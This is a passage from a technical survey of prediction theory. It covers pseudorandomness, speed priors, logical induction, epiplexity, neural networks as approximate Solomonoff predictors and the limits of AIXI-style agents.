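However, failure on all these sequences need not be likely. Olszewski and Sandroni note that for any finite list of possible data sources, an ignorant expert can choose theories at random and very probably pass the test, whichever source on the list generates the data.

Knowing something about the data also helps the tester. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) assumes that the probability of a string does not depend on the order of its symbols, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Under that assumption, an ignorant expert cannot manipulate a certain test that needs only the forecasts actually made. But this test requires an infinite record. With finite data, an ignorant expert can pass any such test that an informed expert is likely to pass.

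## Limits set by computing time

A short program can print millions of symbols per second, and the sequence may still be unpredictable to anyone with a real computer. Cryptographers use such sequences to encrypt messages, because an eavesdropper who could predict the bits could read the messages. Legg's hard sequences are different because they take too long to compute.

### Pseudorandom generators

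A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that the seed fully determines. In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali required that no efficient predictor guess the next bit of the output with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. In the same year, Andrew Yao required that no efficient test distinguish the output from coin tosses. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most like a power of the seed length k. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/k^c for every number c.

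Yao proved that the two requirements are equivalent. A good predictor gives a test that accepts a string if the predictor correctly guesses a chosen bit from the bits before it. Random strings pass this test half the time, and the generator's outputs pass more often.

Conversely, a test that accepts the generator's n-bit outputs more often than random strings, by a margin of ε, can be used to predict one of the generator's bits from the bits before it. If the first i bits of a string come from the generator and the rest are coin tosses, the probability that the test accepts rises by ε in total as i goes from 0 to n, so at some step from i to i + 1 it rises by at least ε/n. For that i, the predictor takes the generator's first i bits, fills in the remaining bits with coin tosses, and runs the test on the result. If the test accepts, the predictor guesses the coin's value for bit i + 1, and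 otherwise it guesses the opposite. This guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n.

A test with a 1% margin on million-bit outputs therefore guarantees a predictor that is right with probability only 0.50000001. The equivalence still holds because n is at most a power of k, so dividing a noticeable advantage by n cannot make it negligible.

Efficient programs also can't behave noticeably differently with pseudorandom bits than with truly random ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran measurably slower on a generator's output than on real coin tosses, timing it would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, so the generator would not be secure.

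### A known generator with an unknown seed

Some generators encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose everyone knows the program of such a generator but not its 256-bit seed. A Bayesian mixture gives the 2^256 seeds equal weight and guesses the more probable next symbol. By the same halving argument as for a sequence with a 100-bit program, the mixture makes at most 256 errors, however long the sequence. It typically makes about 128, because the remaining seeds split almost evenly on each of the first 256 symbols, and very few wrong seeds remain after that.

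The mixture is computable, but it has to keep track of all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible seeds. A trillion computers, each testing a trillion seeds per second, would need about 4 × 10^45 years to try them all. If the generator is secure, no feasible predictor does noticeably better than random guessing. After a million symbols, a forecaster who always gives probability 1/2 has a log loss of a million bits, while the mixture's is at most 256 bits.

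The margin is an average over random seeds. A predictor whose code happens to contain the right seed makes no errors.

A secure generator sets a stronger limit, in one respect, than reversing a predictor's guesses does. It runs within a fixed polynomial time and defeats every efficient predictor, including those that run far longer than the generator. Reversing a predictor's guesses requires running that predictor, so it takes at least as long, and another predictor may predict the resulting sequence easily.

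Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist exactly when one-way functions do. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Hard to invert means that, given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Proving that such functions exist would also settle an open problem by showing that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a seed that fits the data. The theory describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so the security of a particular generator with a 256-bit seed is a further assumption, supported mainly by failed attempts to break the generator.

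### How much of the past a predictor needs

Most data do not come from a cipher. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, ask how many recent symbols a predictor needs in order to do nearly as well as one that knows the true distribution and the entire past. Their answer depends on the mutual information I between past and future, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the past reduces the log loss on everything still to come. The best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average excess log loss of at most

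I/ℓ bits per symbol.

The proof shows that when the short-memory predictor forecasts badly because it lacks information about the distant past, the next symbol reveals some of that information. That symbol then stays in the window for the next ℓ rounds. The distant past holds only I bits of information about the future, so the total excess over a block of ℓ symbols is at most I.

In a hidden Markov model with m states, the current state carries everything the past can reveal about the future, so I is at most log m. An average excess of ε bits therefore requires a window of only

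ℓ = (log m)/ε symbols.

With 1,024 states and ε = 0.1, the window is 100 symbols long. The bound holds even if the model's starting state affects its output indefinitely. For example, if the model repeats a random block of 1,000 bits forever, the last 20 bits identify the position in the block about 99.9% of the time, which is enough to predict the next bit.

The result is surprising because the memory needed to store everything relevant about the past can be exponentially larger than I, as in examples Sharan and colleagues cite. They also point out that a predictor can have a low average error while missing every long-range connection in a text, so average error may be the wrong goal for systems meant to follow a story. They suggest scoring predictions at selected points instead, as a question-answering test does.

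Prediction from a short window can still be hard to compute. The 256-bit generator has an I of at most 256 bits, so the best predictor with a window of 25,600 symbols has an average excess of at most 0.01 bits. But computing that predictor's forecasts in effect requires finding the seed.

For hidden Markov models, Sharan and colleagues prove that simply counting what followed earlier occurrences of the window works on a single long sequence, provided ε is not too small. With an alphabet of d symbols, the sequence must have a length of about

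d^(c (log m)/ε),

where c is a constant. A binary window of 100 symbols already has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible values. The model itself has only about m² + md parameters, roughly a million in this example. A learner with unlimited computing time would need an amount of data that grows in proportion to that number for a fixed ε.

An efficient method that did much better would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. One such problem is learning a parity with noise. A learner sees random strings of k bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but a fixed share of the labels, say 10%, are wrong. If all the labels were correct, the learner could find the positions by solving linear equations after slightly more than k examples. Testing all 2^k sets of positions against the data still works when some labels are wrong,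 but it takes exponential time, and the best known algorithm is only slightly faster than that.

A hidden Markov model can output k random bits followed by their noisy parity, because its state only has to record the position in the string and the parity so far. Using constructions of this kind, Sharan and colleagues prove that for some models with m states, predicting with an average error of ε takes at least as much time or data as learning a noisy parity on a number of bits proportional to (log m)/ε.

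For large alphabets, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d needs at least d^(c′ (log m)/ε) symbols, for some constant c′. This matches the counting method up to the constant in the exponent. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify, for certain large random sets of constraints, that every assignment of values leaves many of them unsatisfied.

These results describe worst-case models, and typical data may be easier. A parity changes whenever a single relevant bit changes, so the hard models are very sensitive to noise. Sharan and colleagues suggest that far less data might be enough if a source stays predictable even when some symbols are corrupted, but they do not prove it.

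### Weighing programs by running time

Levin search looks for a program that prints the data, favouring programs that are short and fast. It proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs every program of at most i bits, giving a b-bit program 2^(i−b) steps. A b-bit program that prints the data in t steps therefore finishes in the first phase i that is at least b + log₂ t. By the step count in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* by Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), finding a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps requires about 6 × 10^10 steps in total, and finding a 100-bit program with the same running time requires about 3 × 10^35.

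Jürgen Schmidhuber used this search in 2002 to define the speed prior, a computable alternative to Solomonoff's mixture M. Filan and colleagues analysed his prior, S_Fast, and their own variant, S_Kt. Both add up the weights of all programs that print the data and give slower programs less weight. The table shows the weight of a program of b bits that takes t steps, and the proven limit on wrong guesses for sequences that some program prints in polynomial time.

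| Mixture | Weight of a program | Wrong guesses in n rounds | Time to compute a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−b) | At most a constant | Incomputable |
| S_Kt | 2^(−b)/t | Order log n | At most doubly exponential in n; exponential on these sequences |
| S_Fast | About 2^(−2b)/t | Order log n | At most exponential in n; polynomial on these sequences |

The logarithm comes from the penalty for time. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print n symbols. S_Kt gives the first n symbols a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n², so its log loss is at most 100 + 2 log n bits, or about 140 bits after a million symbols. The predictor therefore makes at most 140 errors on those million symbols.

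When the data are noisy, S_Kt still has a guarantee if an efficient program can compute the environment's probabilities to within a constant factor. Its excess loss then satisfies the bound for ordinary mixtures, except that a term of order log n replaces the constant ln(1/w(μ)). The same proof fails for S_Fast because S_Fast counts program length twice, so it may give a string only about the square of its true probability. For a fair coin, this allows an excess log loss proportional to n, so the bound guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no such guarantee for noisy data, but the question is open.

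Neither speed prior can be approximated closely in polynomial time. The proof adapts Putnam's argument to polynomial-time computation. If a close approximation could be computed in polynomial time, so could the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the one it predicts. The predictor would be wrong on every bit of that sequence, but it makes only about log n errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

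S_Fast cannot predict the 256-bit generator in practice, even though it takes only polynomial time on sequences that an efficient program prints. Its running time includes a constant factor of about 2^(2b), where b is the length of the program that prints the sequence. That program includes the seed, so for a typical seed b is at least about 256 and the factor is at least about 2^512.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time. It requires two limits fixed in advance: a polynomial limit on the environment's computing time, and a limit, growing like log n, on how much of its program the environment may use by round n. Only polynomially many programs of that length exist, so an efficient predictor can consider them all. Filan and colleagues point out that this predictor may fail on environments that need slightly more time, whereas S_Kt needs no limit in advance.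 With a program limit of exactly log n bits, Vovk's method would not consider all 256-bit seeds until round 2^256.

### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty that comes from a lack of computing time. For example, the axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of the answer too. Yet someone who has not computed the digit should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

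*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a predictor's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price on day n is the predictor's probability for the statement that day. A slow process keeps proving theorems, while traders, which are efficient programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader exploits the market if, across all assignments of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

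Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears. After that it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute prices that no efficient trader exploits. Each day the program combines the strategies of a growing number of traders, each with a limited budget, into one order. It then searches for prices at which this order can gain at most a tiny amount.

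The search for prices could fail for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would profit at any price. To prevent this, traders must change their orders continuously as prices change, so a trader that switches from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. Vovk's defensive forecasting relies on a similar condition.

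The prices reflect patterns long before proofs are available. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof is far longer than anything the process has reached. When there is no pattern to find, the prices settle at the frequency with which the statements are true. Suppose the nth statement is that a particular digit of π, too far out to compute in time, is a 7. If no efficient method can pick out statements that are true more or less often than 10% of the time, the price on day n tends to 10 cents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying such prices to the statement that another program will cooperate, so that an agent can assign it a probability before finding a proof.

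Good calibration is harder to guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π decides whether all the statements in a group are true. A probability of 50% is right for each statement, but after a group of a billion true statements, the forecasts look badly calibrated. On such a sequence, their algorithm's forecasts are provably unbiased only on statements spaced far enough apart that each answer is known before the next forecast.

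These guarantees all hold only in the limit. No computable function can give, for every provable statement and every margin, a deadline after which the statement's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no method can do in general. One could search for a proof and, in parallel, try smaller and smaller margins, looking for a price that is still outside the margin after the deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays below $1 by some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

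### Structure and noise for a time-limited observer

Finzi and colleagues ask how much of the data a predictor with limited time can learn, and how much must look like noise to it. Let X be a random data set. Among all programs that compute probabilities for X, and draw samples from them, within T steps, choose the program P that minimizes

(length of P) + (expected log loss of P on X).

For the chosen program, the first term is the epiplexity of X, which measures the structure worth storing in a model. The second is the time-bounded entropy of X, which measures what remains unpredictable. This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit on the models.

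Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity both depend on how much computing time the observer has. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The ordinary entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. For an efficient observer, the time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and the epiplexity is a small constant, because no efficient model predicts the output noticeably better than one that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. A deterministic program can therefore increase the randomness that an efficient observer measures, but not the randomness measured by an observer with unlimited time.

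Proving that a source has high epiplexity is harder. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that for some sources of n-bit strings, epiplexity grows at least logarithmically with n. They acknowledge that this is far less than the structure they see in natural data.

Since nobody can search all programs, both quantities are estimated by training neural networks. The simpler method takes the network's log loss on each new piece of data during training, subtracts the finished network's log loss on the same piece, and adds up the differences. A stricter method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. It takes two to ten times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly.

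One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that hold 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. All the rules are about equally short, but prediction accuracy varied greatly between them.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
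|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The network quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The network made no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly as computing time increased | Medium | High |

These estimates depend on what a trained network learns, so the result for rule 30 does not prove that every fast program would fail. In fact, simulating the rule for 48 steps takes very little time.

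The order of the data also matters to a time-limited observer. In ordinary information theory, predicting X and then Y takes the same total number of bits as predicting Y and then X. If Y is a reversible one-way function of X, an efficient observer needs more bits for the second order, because it must recover X from Y. Finzi and colleagues prove that the difference grows faster than log n for n-bit strings.

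In an experiment on the effect of data order, one set of networks saw the moves of chess games followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other set saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second set predicted less accurately (higher time-bounded entropy) but learned more structure (higher epiplexity). With little computing time, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics that were the same in both orders.

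## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

Computing a Bayesian mixture over all short programs takes far too long, but a neural network can learn to approximate a mixture from examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds sequences to the network and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the network's log loss on the next symbol. Large language models learn from text this way.

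### Why training on many tasks produces a mixture

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of the three coins in the earlier mixture example, with biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the coin is picked at random and not revealed to the network. Among the sequences that begin with a head, the second toss is a head 55.3% of the time, because the 0.7 coin produces more of these sequences than either of the other two. A forecast of 0.553 therefore gives the lowest average log loss after one head, and the exact mixture of the three coins gives the same forecast.

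In general, let w(ν) be the share of training sequences that come from task ν. The training data then follow the mixture ξ, and the average log loss of a predictor ρ on them is

H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ).

H(ξ) is the entropy of the sequences, which no predictor can reduce. D(ξ‖ρ) is the relative entropy over whole strings, and it is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The mixture ξ is therefore the only predictor that minimizes the training objective. Its prior weights are the task frequencies in the training data.

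The parameters stay fixed after training, but the network still adapts to a new coin because its forecasts depend on the symbols seen so far. Researchers call this in-context learning and describe the network as an amortised Bayesian predictor, since training does the computationally demanding part of inference once, in advance.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by Tim Genewein and colleagues, describes several tests of the argument on tasks for which researchers can compute the exact mixture. The first test used LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. After training on many coins, they matched the exact mixture's forecasts on new ones, and their memory tracked the numbers of heads and tails. In a harder test, where the coin's bias jumped at unannounced times, LSTMs and Transformers closely matched the exact mixture and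 quickly dropped their old estimates of the bias after a jump. The networks did worse when the jumps followed a different pattern from the one in training, as does the exact mixture for the training pattern.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by random programs instead of coins. A universal machine fed fair coin tosses outputs sequences with the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor M assigns to them, so an ideal network trained on these sequences would learn to forecast like M. Because some programs run forever, they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols, and limited it to 200 memory cells. The resulting distribution approaches M as these limits grow, but for any fixed limits it is computable, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

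Their machine, BrainPhoque, has only seven instructions. Most random programs for it print nothing of interest, so they drew programs from a distribution that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. This change preserves universality, as does switching from a fair coin to a biased one. They prove that universality holds for any computable distribution that gives every finite program positive probability and each infinite input probability zero.

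The experiments used five kinds of network, each in three sizes. One was the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, which can directly consult all the earlier symbols in a window. Another was the LSTM, and the other three were simple recurrent networks, with or without an external memory. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. The table shows how the networks performed on new sequences of the same length.

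| Data for training and testing | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources whose next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols | The exact mixture, computed by a method called context tree weighting | The largest Transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The true source | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
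| Random BrainPhoque programs | An upper bound on M's log loss | All the networks did better than the bound |

The first row is the strongest evidence because the exact answer is known. The bound in the third row comes from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced the sequence. Other programs may print the same sequence, so M's own loss can be much lower than the bound, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call rather loose. A network that beats the bound without ever seeing the program has still done well, but this doesn't show how close the network is to M.

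Two further results fit the theory. The networks had higher regret on sequences generated by longer programs, as one would expect of a predictor that favours simplicity. Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than chance on the algorithmic tasks, so some of what they had learned carried over.

### Sequences longer than those in training

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The Transformers failed, including those that had matched the exact mixture on 256 symbols. LSTMs got worse more gradually. Context tree weighting, which computes the mixture directly, works at any length.

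The training loss covers only the first 256 forecasts, so two networks with the same loss can behave completely differently from round 257 onwards. The 2026 review suggests that the Transformers failed because they represent each symbol's position by a code and had not been trained on the codes for later positions. Beyond the training length, a network's behaviour depends on its design and the Bayesian argument gives no guarantee, whereas Solomonoff's bound covers an infinite sequence.

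In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks. The bound also holds for data unlike the training data. Bayesian learning weighs many parameter settings, whereas ordinary training ends with one.

### What larger networks learn

No one can compute the exact mixture for the text that large language models learn from, so researchers use compression as an indirect test. A lower total log loss means a shorter code. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks now lead several compression contests, including the Hutter Prize, in which entrants compress 1 GB of Wikipedia with limited computing resources.

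In one study that the 2026 review describes, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, to compress images and audio. It reduced images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. The model had evidently learned to detect patterns that are not specific to language.

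These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla occupies 140 GB, and the data set was 1 GB, so a description that includes the model is far longer than the original data. Much smaller networks, with up to 20 million parameters, can beat standard compressors even when their size is included. But *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that such networks generally transfer poorly to kinds of data absent from their training. Nobody yet knows at what size, or with what training data, networks begin to compress unfamiliar kinds of data well.

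Networks can also learn to approximate the results of a long computation. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a Transformer on positions from 10 million chess games, each evaluated by the chess engine Stockfish 16. The network learned to estimate Stockfish's evaluations of new positions, and it played strong chess without searching ahead. It remained weaker than Stockfish, even with 270 million parameters.

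Other evidence counts against the Bayesian account. When the order of the data does not matter, as with coin tosses, a Bayesian forecaster should expect its forecast to stay the same on average after the next observation. For example, the mixture of three coins forecasts heads with probability 0.553 after one head. Another head would raise the forecast to 0.596, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two values, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities for head and tail, is again 0.553. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that the large language models they tested systematically violate this property.

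*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real networks do not reach. This is correct, but it means the theory predicts little about real networks unless someone can show how much a small departure from the optimum matters.

The review splits the expected loss of a network ρ in an environment μ into the entropy of μ, the regret of the universal predictor M, and the gap between M and ρ. It writes the gap as D(M‖ρ), which is an average over data from M. But the loss in μ depends on the gap averaged over data from μ, and that average can be far larger.

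### A small average gap can hide a large error

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, an October 2026 preprint, Li and Teng work out how much larger. They disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.

Let η be the training gap D(ξ‖ρ), the number of bits by which a predictor's average log loss on the training mixture exceeds the minimum. Consider an environment μ with weight w in the mixture. The exact mixture's total squared error in μ is at most ln(1/w). Li and Teng prove that the approximate predictor's is at most about

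1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The term η/w arises because a share w of the training sequences comes from μ, so an extra loss of η/w bits on those sequences alone adds only η bits to the average.

Errors of this size are possible. For example, an environment might always produce the same infinite sequence z, and the mixture might give a prefix y of z a probability of 2^(−20), so that about one training sequence in a million begins with y. A predictor could then match the mixture's forecasts everywhere except in the 10,485 rounds that follow y along z, where it forecasts 1/2.

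Each altered forecast increases the loss by at most one bit, and only on sequences that begin with y. The training gap is therefore at most 10,485 × 2^(−20), just under 0.01 bits. In the environment that produces z, however, the predictor makes all 10,485 altered forecasts. Each adds (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ to the squared error, so together they add about 5,240. If w is also close to 2^(−20), the exact mixture's total squared error in this environment is at most about 14.

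The average over all environments hardly changes. Li and Teng prove that the approximate predictor's average squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most

(ln 2) η,

which is less than 0.007 for η = 0.01. The environment that produces z has an error of about 5,240, but with a weight of 2^(−20) it adds only 0.005 to the average.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture's forecast is the weighted mean of the candidates' forecasts. The average squared error of any other forecast therefore exceeds the mixture's by the squared distance between the two forecasts, just as the expected squared error of a forecast for the 0.7 coin is 0.21 plus the squared distance from 0.7. Averaging the bounds for individual environments would not work, because each environment would contribute w × η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many environments is infinite.

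The result for averages doesn't hold for every measure of error. It can fail for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Suppose the sequence is all ones with probability 3/4 and all zeros with probability 1/4. The mixture gives probability 0.75 to the first symbol being a 1, but a probability of 0.9 minimizes the average Hellinger error. Predictors close to the mixture can then have an average excess of order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

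With Solomonoff's weights, w is roughly 2^(−K(μ)), so the penalty η/w grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. For a complexity of 100 bits and η = 0.01, the penalty is about 10^28, while the exact mixture's total squared error is at most about 69. Li and Teng prove that penalties of this order can occur in infinitely many environments.

The paper suggests that the contrast between the two bounds helps explain why models with strong average scores can do badly on rare tasks. The theorems prove that a predictor with a tiny training gap can fail in this way, but they don't prove that ordinary training produces such a predictor. A training set of 64 million sequences would contain about 60 that begin with y, and a network might learn to continue z from those or from similar sequences. The paper has no experiments that could settle whether it would.

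Li and Teng also consider learning from a finite number m of training sequences. The average squared error then includes an extra term that shrinks exponentially with m, but the proof gives an extremely slow rate. If every binary string of length 256 can occur, the rarest has probability at most 2^(−256), and the bound becomes useful only after more than 2^512 sequences.

### When the tasks change after training

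People rarely use a network on exactly the mixture of tasks it learned from. Suppose no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the network's average squared error then exceeds that of the best mixture for the new tasks by at most

(ln 2) (√(log C) + √(Cη))².

The table gives the value of this bound for η = 0.01.

| C | Example | Bound on extra squared error |
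|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same mixture as in training | 0.007 |
| 10 | A family of tasks that made up a tenth of training | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | A family that made up a thousandth of training | 28 |
| 2^20 | One environment with weight 2^(−20) | 7,900 |

The bound for a family of tasks depends on the family's total share of the training data, however rare each task in it is. Developers therefore have a reason to add real or artificial examples of important but rare tasks. If they raise a family's share from a thousandth to a tenth and reach the same training gap, the bound falls from 28 to 3.2.

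The theorem also applies to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished network on new tasks. Developers often mix in old data so that the network doesn't forget what it learned. With equal shares of old and new data and a gap of 0.01 on the combined mixture, the bound is about 0.9 for both sets of tasks. Increasing the share of new data tightens the bound for the new tasks and loosens it for the old ones.

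A change of reference machine is another shift of this kind. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, the losses of the exact Solomonoff predictors differ by order c. For an approximate predictor, the bound has an additional term of order 4^c η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, this term is about 10,500, so a change of machine that adds about ten bits to an exact predictor's loss may add far more to an approximate predictor's.

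Li and Teng sketch two ways to protect performance in rare environments. Developers who can label training sequences by category could minimize the gap in the worst category instead of the average gap. Developers could also minimize the average squared log loss of whole sequences, so that rare but very large losses count for more. Squaring the loss replaces η/w with √(η/w) in the bound, but η then measures the gap in the new objective, and the bound gains a term that grows like log n. Li and Teng leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training.

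### Is Solomonoff's predictor a useful ideal?

Several researchers regard M as the ideal that machine learning is approaching. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that modern sequence models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's method so far. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes Universal AI, a theory of ideal agents built on Solomonoff's method, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explicitly tries to approximate the best possible compression algorithm with a neural network.

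Another argument for the ideal concerns untrained networks. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues examined networks that compute Boolean functions, which map rows of zeros and ones to a single 0 or 1. When the parameters are random, the probability that the network computes a function f is roughly 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃(f) is an estimate of f's complexity from a standard compression method. This pattern hardly depends on how one draws the parameters. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method, since both allow every hypothesis but strongly favour simple ones. If real data are simple in the same sense, this bias would help explain why networks do well on new examples. Sterkenburg also lists Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 paper *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* among works that draw on Solomonoff to understand deep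 learning.

Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within chosen limits on program length and running time. By this standard, even a predictor that always guesses 0 approximates a version of M. The claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff's ideal would then be true whatever methods the field had developed.

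This objection is weaker when researchers choose the machine in advance. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose BrainPhoque, and a predictor that always guesses 0 with certainty would have infinite log loss on its output. Whether a network approximates that machine's mixture is a factual question, although they had only a loose bound with which to answer it. For language models, nobody has specified the machine and the entropy of human text is unknown, so nobody can measure how far a model is from the ideal predictor.

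His second objection applies even with a fixed machine. Every network is computable, so no network, however large, has M's guarantee of convergence in every computable environment. A developer also can't use convergence in the limit of unlimited resources to determine which of two finite networks will forecast better next year.

Sterkenburg accepts that the bias Mingard and colleagues found is interesting and possibly significant. He sees it as a particular assumption about the data, tied to a particular kind of compression, and thinks that calling it a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity adds little.

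Grau-Moya and colleagues also made an assumption about the data when they chose a machine. They acknowledge that their machine may not give high probability to the tasks people care about, whereas human-written text already reflects those tasks. They propose searching for a distribution over programs that favours such tasks, which their theorem allows without loss of universality. But the theorem holds equally for distributions that favour useless programs, so choosing a suitable one requires knowledge of the tasks.

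## Why good forecasts do not ensure good actions

A predictor that only watches a sequence sees the next symbol regardless of its forecast, so it can use each symbol to test every candidate environment. An agent that uses forecasts to choose actions sees only the results of the actions it takes. Its forecasts become accurate for the sequence of actions it follows, but may stay wrong forever about other sequences.

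### Forecasts on and off the agent's path

At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action. An environment μ now determines the probability of each observation and reward from the history and the latest action.

The value of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, with less weight on later ones. Under geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead has a weight proportional to γ^k, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps account for 99% of the total weight. The agent's effective horizon is the stretch of upcoming steps that accounts for nearly all the weight.

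Bayesian mixtures work as before, except that each candidate's forecasts depend on the actions. If the true environment is on the list, dominance holds for the histories that any given policy produces, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies. Leike concludes that the mixture's forecast of the value of the agent's own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This result covers only the policy that the agent follows. If the mixture underestimates the value of another policy, the agent may never try it and so may never get the data that would correct the mistake.

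### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with the maximisation of expected reward to define an agent he called AIXI. Its mixture adds up 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that, when fed the agent's actions, print the observations and rewards seen so far. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaging over all possible future responses with the mixture's probabilities and assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step.

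AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to raise its later rewards by more than the reward it gives up by trying it. *From AGI to ASI* says that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment. The paper also says that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though other agents may do better in a particular environment.

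AIXI is incomputable because its mixture is incomputable. Choosing the best action adds a difficulty, since it requires determining whether two actions have exactly the same value. Leike shows that an agent that settles for an action whose value is within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

### An action the agent never tries

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, and action B is irreversible. The agent assigns a weight of 0.05 to the possibility that B gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a weight of 0.95 to the possibility that B gives 0 forever.

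The value of A is 0.1 and the value of B is 0.05, whatever the discount rate, so the agent chooses A. Suppose B would in fact give a reward of 1 per step forever. A gives 0.1 in both candidate environments, so each reward from A leaves their weights unchanged. After a million steps, the agent still assigns B's true outcome a probability of 0.05. It has forecast every reward perfectly, with a log loss of zero, but has received 0.1 per step instead of 1.

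If a passive predictor with the same prior watches someone else choose B, its log loss on the first reward is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and its forecasts are perfect from then on.

The agent has not miscalculated. Given its prior, refusing B is the right decision, and if B is a trap, refusing protects the agent. If the agent could go back to A, a failed trial of B would lose it only one step of reward, so trying B once would have a value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1γ. With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.136, more than the 0.1 from staying with A, so the agent would try B and learn what it yields. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.0975, so an agent that discounts the future this heavily would refuse even a reversible trial.

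### Priors that dictate behaviour

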